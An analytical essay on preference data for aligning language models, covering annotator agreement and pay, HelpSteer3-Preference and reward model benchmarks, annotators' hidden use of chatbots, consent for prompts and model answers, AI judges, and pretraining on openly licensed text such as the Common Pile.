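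Kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their ratings. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave ratings near −2 or 2, while Translated's clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained people to judge more decisively, or that Translated's prompts, from an older collection, were easier. The code prompts came from the same collection, yet Scale's annotators still rated them decisively, so the vendor seems the more likely explanation. Translated's part of the data has the lowest kappa, 0.857 against 0.896 for Scale's general questions. But a rough calculation from the published spreads puts the average squared gap between ratings at a little over 0.8 in both. Translated's annotators disagreed about as much as Scale's and had a lower kappa because their ratings varied less overall.

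### What reward models and final models add

Training a reward model on the dataset and testing it gives a check on quality that doesn't depend on annotator agreement. RM-Bench tests the model on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a planted error, sometimes a single wrong word. JudgeBench tests whether it can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues report 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, but the two scores come from different reward models, each trained on only part of the dataset.

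| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, languages other than English | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

All four reward models started from the same language model. The one trained on the full dataset scored lower than the models trained on either of its parts, and only about a point higher than the one trained on its predecessor, a dataset less than a quarter of the size. So a large share of the ten-point gain over earlier reward models must have come from something other than the new judgments, such as the newer starting model.

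Style explains part of the difference between the two halves. The English reward model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. The annotators' choices in the English data apparently trained the reward model to score longer answers higher, which kappa could not show.

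Benchmarks may not test what the annotators were told to look for. Nvidia asked its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgments scored 54.8 per cent on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to chance, because JudgeBench scores those questions on correctness alone. The model is therefore a poor judge of competition code, but its score doesn't show that the programmers did bad work.

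The last test is to train a language model and see how it behaves. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with each of three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions. Before this training, the model scored 62.4. The English reward model raised the score to 87.0, and an older Nvidia reward model raised it to 80.7. The multilingual reward model, which was the best at spotting planted errors, raised it only to 69.8. The three ranked in the same order on MT Bench, a smaller test that GPT-4 Turbo grades.

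The part of the dataset with the lowest kappa produced the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score, and that reward model produced the weakest assistant of the three. The assistant's score isn't a conclusive measure of label quality either. A model that grades answers may favor longer ones, as the English annotators did, and the score also depends on the starting model, the prompts and the training method.

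### Volunteers, crowdworkers and vendors

Wang and colleagues rate OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF poor on both quality and diversity, and their own dataset good on both. They object that the older projects used answers from weak models, simple prompts, and crowdworkers or volunteers with few quality controls. Nvidia is judging its own work, though the criticisms are specific and plausible. The ranking is weak evidence about volunteers themselves, because the datasets also differ in the age of the models, the difficulty of the prompts and the amount of checking. A volunteer who had to choose between two bad answers in 2023 might do very well with Nvidia's prompts and guidelines.

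The usual measures don't cover all three sources. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator for each prompt, so nobody can calculate agreement between annotators for them.

| | Volunteers (OpenAssistant) | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF, PRISM) | Vendors (HelpSteer3-Preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | no figure comparable with Nvidia's | impossible to calculate | 0.890, after filtering |
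| Reward model | not in Nvidia's tests | not in Nvidia's tests | up to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench |
| Final model | smaller gain from reinforcement learning than InstructGPT's | no comparable test | Arena Hard score up from 62.4 to 87.0 |

A fair comparison would give the same items to each group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) comes close, though its task was deciding how many people "they" refers to. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers. Locally recruited students were right 80.8 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference.

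Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and the students cost $68.75. Including what the researchers paid for discarded work, the crowdworkers cost $93.33 per 100 usable examples. When accuracy is also taken into account, 100 correct labels cost about $136 from crowdworkers and $85 from the students, so recruiting carefully and paying a higher rate was cheaper.

The nearest evidence on volunteers comes from surveys. *Paying participants*, by More, Burd and colleagues, found no difference in data quality between paid and unpaid undergraduates, or between unpaid members of the public and workers on Mechanical Turk. Filling in a questionnaire is easier than comparing two long answers about chemistry, so the finding suggests only that people don't become careless simply because they are unpaid. Payment may still bring in more people and a wider range of them.

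### Clear rules and higher pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) ran the most direct experiment on working conditions and accuracy, reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier. A third of the participants received precise rules, for example that a doorstep could be at most two centimetres high and that a ramp must have a handrail. Another third received an incomplete version of the rules, and the rest were told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of a base payment of £4.50.

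Clear rules made a large difference. Annotators were 85.6 per cent accurate with the full rules, 76.8 per cent with the incomplete ones and 74.9 per cent with the general standard. Those with clear rules were also more likely to say the instructions had helped a lot. The bonus mattered much less, with 80.1 per cent accuracy for those who could earn it and 78.2 per cent for those who couldn't. Its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7 per cent when offered the bonus. Annotators who could earn it spent 27 per cent longer on each image, so they seem to have tried harder.

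The rules' advantage comes partly from the study's design. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs by applying those same rules, so an annotator who had never heard of the handrail requirement and sensibly accepted a gentle ramp without one was marked wrong. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules follow German building codes and that accessibility isn't a matter of taste. That is reasonable for doorways but not for preference data. Telling annotators always to prefer the shorter answer would greatly raise agreement, but the dataset would then record the instruction instead of what people like.

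The experiment also didn't test a higher wage. The £3 was a prize for accuracy, paid if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Participants read that the base rate was £4.50 an hour, but they received £4.50 for labelling that took less than five minutes on average, or about £58 an hour. The result therefore can't show what happens when someone's pay rises from $2 to $15 an hour.

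A prize for accuracy does give annotators a reason to take care, whereas an hourly wage pays the same for a careful reading as for a quick glance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who chooses how much effort to make when the company can't observe it. The company therefore needs some way to reward care, such as mixing in questions with known answers. Under the rule in the doorway experiment, someone who is right 75 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of the bonus, and someone who is right 85 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance. Those ten points of accuracy raise the expected bonus by about 88 pence. But nearly one in five of the better annotators would still miss the bonus through bad luck, so it should only be paid on top of a fair wage.

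Experiments that varied ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk have produced conflicting results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), 800 workers looked for differences between pictures, and those with higher base pay found more of them. The researchers thought that people worked harder to make sure the buyer accepted their work. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues followed 359 workers over time and found that neither starting pay nor raises substantially affected performance.

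In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73 per cent of workers said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49 per cent said higher pay would. One warned that extremely high rates make workers rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. A buyer can prevent this by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each person.

### Annotators who secretly use language models

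*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise research abstracts used a language model to do it. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about a third.

The follow-up also tested ways to stop people using language models, with 720 people in nine groups. An estimated 27.6 per cent of those who faced no restriction used a model. That fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked people directly not to and showed the text as an image, which is harder to copy. A vague request to use "your own words" had little effect. These estimates are old, and showing text as an image is now a much weaker deterrent because current models read images easily.

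The model-generated summaries kept more of the essential keywords (40.1 per cent against 31.2 per cent) but were much more like one another. In preference data, this similarity could make an affected dataset look better, because annotators who consult the same model will tend to agree, and kappa may well go up. A vote also has no writing style that could reveal the use of a model. If annotators ask a model which answer is better and click accordingly, the buyer is paying human rates for AI feedback.

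For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language model use in their data. The share was higher among the most experienced researchers, which suggests that others had missed model use in theirs. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

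Pay per task gives annotators an obvious motive to use a model. Someone paid $2.17 for a ten-minute comparison could let a model choose and write the explanation, finish in two minutes and earn $65 an hour instead of $13. But none of these studies tested whether hourly pay reduces the temptation. Prolific's workers received the equivalent of £9–10 an hour, much the same as PRISM's participants, and about a third still used a model. Tight time targets can have the same effect as a flat fee. The retail specialist turned to ChatGPT when her vendor cut her target time. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, only two of the 127 people who described the effects on research said that fair pay, meaningful tasks or enough time made model use less common. Pay per task probably does encourage model use, but that conclusion rests on the incentive and a few cases.

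Punishing people suspected of using a model is risky. More than a third of the researchers who had noticed model use rejected the submissions, and 16 per cent withheld payment. Yet the Prolific study's detector flagged 9 per cent of summaries by people who hadn't copied any text. Some of them may have retyped a model's answer, but others had probably written their own. Logging keystrokes would catch more cheating, but it is the kind of monitoring that Outlier's workers complained about. It is safer to ask people plainly not to use a model, pay them for enough time, and give the most important work to a small group the buyer knows.

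### Choices with no stable preference behind them

An honest, well-paid annotator may still have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often enough to undermine the usual interpretation of preference data. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

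Their evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. They compared the ratings each person gave to pairs of nearly identical items and counted a gap of 15 points or more on the 100-point scale as inconsistent. A fifth of the pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, and more than a third in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

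The inconsistency also lowered the harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A safety filter trained on everyone's ratings would therefore be more permissive.

Carelessness would be a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues answer that they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content, which wouldn't happen with random clicking. This reply is fairly convincing for the contested questions but less so for "Hello". PRISM showed up to four answers at once, so a participant may have rated the same greeting higher or lower depending on the answers beside it. The researchers also relied on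 their own judgment to sort cases into types, and they sorted only 44 repeated items, which they had selected for being inconsistent. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, reflect stable preferences. Nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent people makes a better reward model.

Paying annotators more won't give them a preference where they have none, such as between two greetings. A buyer can let them answer "no preference" for the same pay, and can repeat a few items some days later to find questions that people answer inconsistently. Repeating one item in twenty adds 5 per cent to the cost of labelling.

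### Differences that similar answers hide

Annotators can also hold firm preferences that they never get a chance to express in a dataset. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of someone telling a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the religious annotator picks the best of those, and the data show no difference between the two groups.

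To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales from a long-running international survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. Opinions varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

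Most developers obtain candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four such answers included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security. Using more models didn't help much, even in PRISM, which drew on 21. Asking a single model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on data from these more varied sets moved towards the intended values in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with the original, up from roughly half. A GPT-4o judge both chose the training answers and scored the results, so although the experiment shows that the method can teach such differences, it doesn't show whether people would be happier with the outcome.

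Meta used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. It hired them through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. That is about two to six times the $15 that the median American worker reported in the union's survey. All annotators completed training and attention tests, and people checked the written explanations that accompany 44 per cent of the choices. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study disagreement instead of deleting it. Even at these rates, Meta would have learned very little about religious and secular users if the candidate answers had all sounded alike.

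### Whether consent and fair pay change the labels

Fair pay probably leaves the accuracy of each label unchanged or raises it slightly. Better pay did not make work worse in any of these experiments, and the gains were small compared with the effect of clear instructions. The evidence is moderately good for accuracy bonuses on simple tasks and weak for wages, where the studies conflict. It is weaker still for preference data, because nobody has paid two similar groups different wages to compare the same answers. Community Alignment shows that a company can pay well and collect data on a large scale, but it had no poorly paid group for comparison.

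There is even less evidence on consent. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marking cells in images were 3.9 per cent more accurate in the United States when told that the task served a meaningful purpose, but no more accurate in India. The US result was on the edge of statistical significance. Telling people what their work is for seems to do no harm and may help. Consent could still change a dataset by changing who takes part, for example if people with strong privacy concerns decline. A buyer would notice this only by comparing those who accept with those who refuse.

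A developer could cheaply find out whether higher pay improves accuracy. It would randomly assign annotators to the present rate or a living wage, and give both groups enough time, the same instructions and the same pairs of answers to compare. For some pairs, the better answer would already be known. To reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent, the developer would need about 6,000 judgments on those pairs from each group, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. At a dollar or two each, these judgments would cost a small part of a typical $500,000 contract.

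## Prompts, model answers and AI judges: consent beyond the annotators

Even when every annotator is informed and paid, much of the material in a dataset still comes from other people. Nvidia's vendors obtained consent from all of the roughly 6,400 annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, but those annotators contributed only ratings and short explanations, while other people wrote the questions and language models wrote the answers. Many developers now also use a model to judge the answers. This removes the annotators from the record, but that model still depends on the work of everyone whose text and labels trained it.

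### The history of one record

Suppose that in early 2023 someone in Lyon asked ChatGPT, in French, for a more polite version of an email to a landlord about a noisy neighbour, and then for a shorter one. The user shared the conversation through ShareGPT, a browser tool that turned ChatGPT conversations into public web pages. The conversation could then have ended up in HelpSteer3-Preference through the steps that Wang and colleagues describe.

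Nvidia sampled prompts by language from about 90,000 ShareGPT conversations. It used software and manual checks to remove harmful content and personal information, but an email complaining about "the man upstairs" could easily have passed. To keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset, Nvidia replaced the chatbot's first reply with one from another model. The user's second message therefore asks for a shorter version of an email that the user never saw. Two different models answered that message, and three to five paid annotators from Translated compared the answers.

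The answers in the dataset came from 17 models made by six companies: Nvidia, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. Nvidia signed a contract that allowed it to use and release the answers from two of Mistral's models. The annotators had agreed to let their judgments be used, and the companies had given permission through licences or a contract. The user had only shared a web page, and the neighbour had not agreed to anything.

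### ShareGPT, WildChat and Reddit votes

ShareGPT supplied the prompts for all 16,920 code and multilingual records. The collection is labelled CC0, which means that the rights holder gives up every right to the text. A person who shared a link to show a friend a funny answer may not have meant to give up those rights. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "license laundering" for when someone other than the rights holder redistributes a work under the wrong licence. Whether this happened to ShareGPT's users depends on what they accepted when they created their links, not on the label on a later copy.

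The remaining 23,556 records, on general and scientific subjects, started from WildChat. Its makers offered free access to OpenAI's models to users who agreed to have their conversations collected and released, and had about a million conversations by April 2024. Kandpal and Raffel count WildChat as an opt-in collection because people created new text knowing where it would go. This is much better than reusing links, but people who chat without an account can't easily withdraw, and neither can anonymous voters on comparison sites.

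WildChat's ODC-BY licence is weaker evidence of consent than the terms its users accepted. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues explain that this licence covers a collection as a whole, not the individual documents in it. A developer who reuses WildChat should therefore keep a copy of the users' terms as well as the name of the licence.

Nvidia chose WildChat for those records to avoid overlap with its previous dataset, which had used ShareGPT. As a result, 58 per cent of HelpSteer3-Preference has prompts from people who agreed to collection, though this was apparently accidental. A developer who kept only that part would lose every code and multilingual record, including the ones that produced the best score on RM-Bench.

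The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 preferences inferred from votes on Reddit, with no chatbot involved. Suppose someone asks a forum how to sleep better. A comment posted at noon ends the day with 20 points, and one posted at three o'clock ends it with 50. The later comment got more votes in less time, so the dataset records it as the preferred answer. The dataset leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because the extra time could explain the result.

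The people who wrote and voted on those comments wanted to help a stranger or move a good answer up the page. Reddit has since signed licensing agreements with AI developers, as Kandpal and Raffel note, but most people whose text trains models get nothing from such deals. A site's permission may make it lawful to use its archive, but it doesn't show that the commenters agreed.

### Feedback from chatbot users

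Companies can also collect alignment data from their own customers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an unpaid judgment, and the conversation around it supplies the prompt. In late 2025, the main consumer chatbots all relied on users to opt out:

- OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations from free and individual paid accounts unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone".
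- Anthropic had previously left consumer chats out of training by default. In autumn 2025 it asked Claude's users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. It could keep the chats of people who accepted for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused.
- Google used Gemini conversations to improve its services unless the user turned off an activity setting. It could keep chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

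All three companies excluded business customers' data by default. At OpenAI and Anthropic, users who had opted out still gave the company permission to use a whole conversation if they rated an answer in it. Somebody who clicks thumbs-down to complain about bad medical advice probably doesn't expect to let the company use everything they wrote about their symptoms.

A setting that is on by default is poor evidence of consent, because some people who leave it on never noticed it. It would be better for the company to ask, beside the thumbs-down button, whether it may train on that one answer, the whole conversation or neither. Fewer people would agree, and those who did might differ from the rest, for example by having less to hide. But the company would know what each of them had accepted. Because these terms change often, the company should also store the version each user saw.

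### People named in other people's conversations

A user who writes about a neighbour can consent to the use of their own words, but not on the neighbour's behalf. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues used software to remove contact details from their pretraining text, but, as with PRISM, this kind of search would miss a recognisable story about a neighbour who drinks and shouts at night.

Rewriting the prompt protects the neighbour better. Before anyone else sees it, the user or a paid editor could move the flat to another city, turn the drinking into loud music and change the neighbour's job, all without changing the model's task. A second person could then judge whether someone who knew the neighbour would still recognise him. This takes a few minutes per prompt and sometimes removes a detail that made the request difficult, but it is far easier than finding the neighbour and asking for his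 consent.

Middle consent also needs a limit. Taken literally, it would require George W. Bush's permission for a question about who was president in 2006. A workable rule would exempt public figures' public acts and information that people have published about themselves professionally. It would still require consent for a politician's medical history or an accusation against a private person.

### How a model became the judge

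AI feedback began largely as a way to collect fewer human judgments about harm. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one according to a written list of principles. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) explains that these choices replaced the human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic still used people's judgments of helpfulness.

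UltraFeedback, released in 2023, extended AI judging to general questions by having GPT-4 grade answers from many models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which builds on it, a large model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, and the higher-scoring answer in a pair becomes the preferred one. The researchers used a model to cut costs and run large comparisons, but they say they don't aim to fully replace human judgments.

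*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites two early studies with encouraging results. In one, AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. In the other, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though judge models also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. More recent work found that judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on red-teaming conversations that differ from the ones they were built for. A developer who uses AI judges to spare people from reading disturbing text therefore has to check the judges most carefully on that text.

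High agreement with people can also be misleading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a model's agreement with people means nothing if they had no real opinion about the item. The model may have learned to reproduce their reaction to the wording.

### Human, AI and mixed labels compared

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Skywork AI, give the most detailed comparison of human and AI checking in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset, added preference pairs from public sources that had been checked in different ways, and measured the average score on several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone checked the added pairs, which could be chance, and by 2.3 points when people checked them. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added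 0.9 points over using AI judges alone.

The people in this experiment had a lot of help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they had model-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and 74.2 when they had a full set of rules, search engines and AI assistants. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each method, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided judgments may not be real. The full method's gain of 3.2 points is much larger than that. Nvidia banned AI tools for HelpSteer3-Preference to keep its labels human, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a careful person with a tool may do better than either alone.

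Liu and colleagues then used human-labelled examples to guide AI judges in assessing tens of millions of pairs, and kept 26 million. Their best reward model trained on those pairs scored 92.8 per cent on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 for Nvidia's best conventional models, and it had about a ninth as many weights. Mixed labelling can work very well, but these pairs came from more than 40 public datasets, so the result relies on a great deal of earlier work by people Skywork never dealt with.

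*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used less human labelling. A general-purpose model labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. Labels with strong agreement were usually right. The researchers automatically reversed labels with strong disagreement and sent people the uncertain pairs ranked near them. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as a fully human-labelled set, with 6–7 per cent of the human work. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that would be roughly 10,000 to 12,000 human judgments instead of 166,000.

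A small judge can also learn from a sample of human labels and do the rest itself. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with as few as 125 million weights, tiny by current standards, to predict people's choices. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs, and each pair counted in training according to the model's confidence:

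weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. If the small model scores the sleep plan one point above the short answer, P is 0.73 and the pair gets a weight of 0.46. If the scores are equal, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect. This method, with human labels for 20 per cent of HH-RLHF (about 34,000 pairs), beat ordinary training on all the human labels.

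That result is not decisive, because a reward model rather than a person judged the final answers, each experiment ran only once, and the models being trained were small. Confidence weighting also favours pairs in which one answer is obviously better, so it could work well on average and still discard the close or contested cases in which human opinions matter most.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) suggests that human labels contain information that strong models can't supply just by being asked. Models judged where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. An eight-billion-parameter model was the worst judge tested, but after the researchers trained it on human comparisons, it clearly beat leading models without that training. The gap was larger when nothing marked the text as an advertisement and the judge had to work out how the placement would affect a reader. The task is narrow, but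 a developer designing any new product would also lack existing opinions to draw on.

| Source | Labelling compared | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AI alone; people | +0.1 points; +2.3 points | people had search engines and AI tools |
| Xu and colleagues | mixed; all human | about equal, with 6–7% of the human labels | tested on two older datasets |
| Afzali and colleagues | small judge taught by 20–30% of the labels; all human | small judge did better | a reward model did the scoring |
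| *LLMAdBench* | small model taught by people; leading models without that training | small model did better | one narrow task |

### Whether AI feedback solves the labour problem

AI feedback reduces the amount of badly paid and distressing work. If a developer needs only 7 per cent of the human labels, it could pay about 14 times as much for each one on the same budget. That would easily cover a living wage, paid breaks and counselling.

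The remaining work would be harder, though, because Xu and colleagues deliberately leave people the pairs that are difficult for a model. The buyer would have to time the work again and pay more per comparison. Annotators who earned a living from the easy pairs would also lose that income, and higher rates for a few specialists wouldn't help them.

The larger problem is that GPT-4, the judge, learned from text by a vast number of people and from the judgments of OpenAI's annotators, about whom OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing. A dataset labelled entirely by GPT-4 would pass the narrow test of consent because it has no annotators. Its maker could truthfully say that it had underpaid nobody, though the judge might depend on labour as badly paid as any described so far.

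OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can limit commercial use of datasets with GPT-4 labels, such as UltraFeedback. OpenAI can therefore control how others use its model's judgments, but the people whose writing and labels made those judgments possible usually cannot. A judge with openly available weights and a permissive licence avoids this restriction, but it was still trained on other people's text.

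AI feedback therefore works well for reducing human labelling but poorly for obtaining consent. It helps most when the developer has labels from consenting people to train the judge and treats the judge's own training data as a separate problem.

### Base models trained on openly licensed text

Consent beyond the annotators depends mostly on the base model, because almost all the text in the pipeline is pretraining text. Developers can't realistically ask everyone who wrote it for permission, and paying them all would cost far more than training the model. Some researchers have instead restricted pretraining to text whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow anyone to reuse it.

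Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, software and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand to avoid copied material, and checked the thousand largest web domains that claimed an open licence. They also avoided text written by models, because it isn't settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

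They used this collection, the Common Pile, to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *Comma v0.1-2T*, the model trained on two trillion tokens averages 57.4 on 11 benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, trained on unlicensed text with a similar training budget, averages 55.8, and DeepSeekLLM, another comparable model, averages 58.8.

Comma's lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from two programming tests. On the other nine, Llama 2 averages 62.1 and Comma 60.6. The gap is much larger on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, where Comma scores 64.4 and Llama 2 scores 76.2. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. People rarely attach a licence to that sort of writing, though it would be useful for building an assistant that answers questions about sleep or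 landlords.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Comma is still years behind current models despite matching it. Qwen3 8B, which is also no longer new, did better on most of the tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma. Open text is in limited supply, and the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

Later collections have closed part of the gap. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained identical models of 1.7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from four different collections. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, is ordinary web text selected for educational value, and the other three make some claim to open licensing.

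| Training text | Average on 11 tests | Average without MMLU and CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% | 59% |
| Comma's text | 50% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part | 47% | 53% |

MixtureVitae almost matches ordinary web text overall, but only because it does far better on two tests where training on questions and instructions helps. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) report in *MixtureVitae* that they added large amounts of such material, much of it written by models. They accepted only models with permissive licences, but those models were generally trained on the open web. They also included UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and government websites, which they justify including partly on fair-use grounds. MixtureVitae is designed to reduce legal risk and may do that well, but it achieves wide consent less convincingly than the Common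 Pile, which performs worse.

Other projects cover more languages and model sizes. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open pretraining dataset, with much more non-English text than the Common Pile. *The German Commons* (2025) provides 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It scored higher than other low-risk models of similar size, but lower than the Comma models and models trained with fewer restrictions.

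### Whether an open licence is consent

An open licence is real permission from the author, or whoever owns the rights, for anyone to copy and adapt the work. That is much better than having no statement from them at all. Creative Commons licences commonly extend this permission to media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised", so it would be odd to call using such text theft.

Permission to reuse a text still falls short of the consent described earlier for annotators. Somebody who put a Creative Commons licence on a cooking blog in 2008 couldn't have known that a model might be trained on it and then write competing recipes. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues accept that owners may not have thought about language models when they chose a licence. They also cite a sharp rise in websites blocking AI crawlers from mid-2023, after more people had learned that online text was used for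 training. The rise suggests that some authors would have refused if asked, though it doesn't show how many of them had used open licences.

Authors don't always choose the licence freely either. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, applies one to everything its users post. On GitHub, people who report a fault in a piece of software do so under the licence the software's owner chose. Funders require many scientists to publish openly. Creative Commons licences can't be revoked for copies people already have, so authors who change their minds can stop offering the licence to new readers but can't withdraw their text from a dataset.

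Licences that require credit create another difficulty. The maker of a dataset can list its authors, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it. A licence also doesn't provide consent from the people a text describes. The Common Pile, for example, includes centuries of American court decisions, which are free to copy but discuss many people who did not want to be in court.

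Public-domain text needs a different argument. Nearly all writers whose books were published before 1929 are dead and can't be asked for consent. Government reports belong to the public that paid for them. It makes more sense to say that such text doesn't require consent than to pretend that its authors gave it. For living authors, an open licence is best treated as an adequate substitute for consent when asking them is impossible. A developer should accurately describe the result as "trained on openly licensed text", not "trained with authors' consent".

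### Replacing each component

A developer can replace the unconsented parts of a record one at a time. The table lists the scope each replacement satisfies for that part, assuming the developer also informs the people who do the new work and pays them fairly.

| Component | Replacement | What it loses | Scope it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' prompts | commissioned prompts, with private people disguised | some of the variety of real use | middle |
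| Outside models' answers | answers written by people | speed, and practice on the model's own mistakes | wide |
| Outside models' answers | answers from an openly licensed model | quality | wide, if an open licence is enough |
| Ordinary base model | Comma or a successor | several years of progress and much everyday knowledge | wide, if an open licence is enough |
| AI judge | human judges without AI tools | low cost and consistency | wide |

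Prompts are the best place to start. HelpSteer3-Preference needed only about 40,000, and a person can write one in minutes. People who are paid to invent questions may produce tidy ones that nobody would really ask, but letting participants choose their own subjects, as PRISM did, avoids much of this. A developer could ask contributors to write about a problem from their own week and disguise anyone else involved. It would still struggle to collect the requests people type in a panic, but it could ask chatbot users for permission to use those, one conversation at a time.

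Answers written by people suit demonstrations better than preference data. As OpenAssistant's makers suspected, a model probably learns more from rankings of its own answers. The developer's own openly licensed model should therefore write the answers for preference data, even though they will be worse than answers from Nvidia's 17 models. Annotators would then correct that model's own faults.

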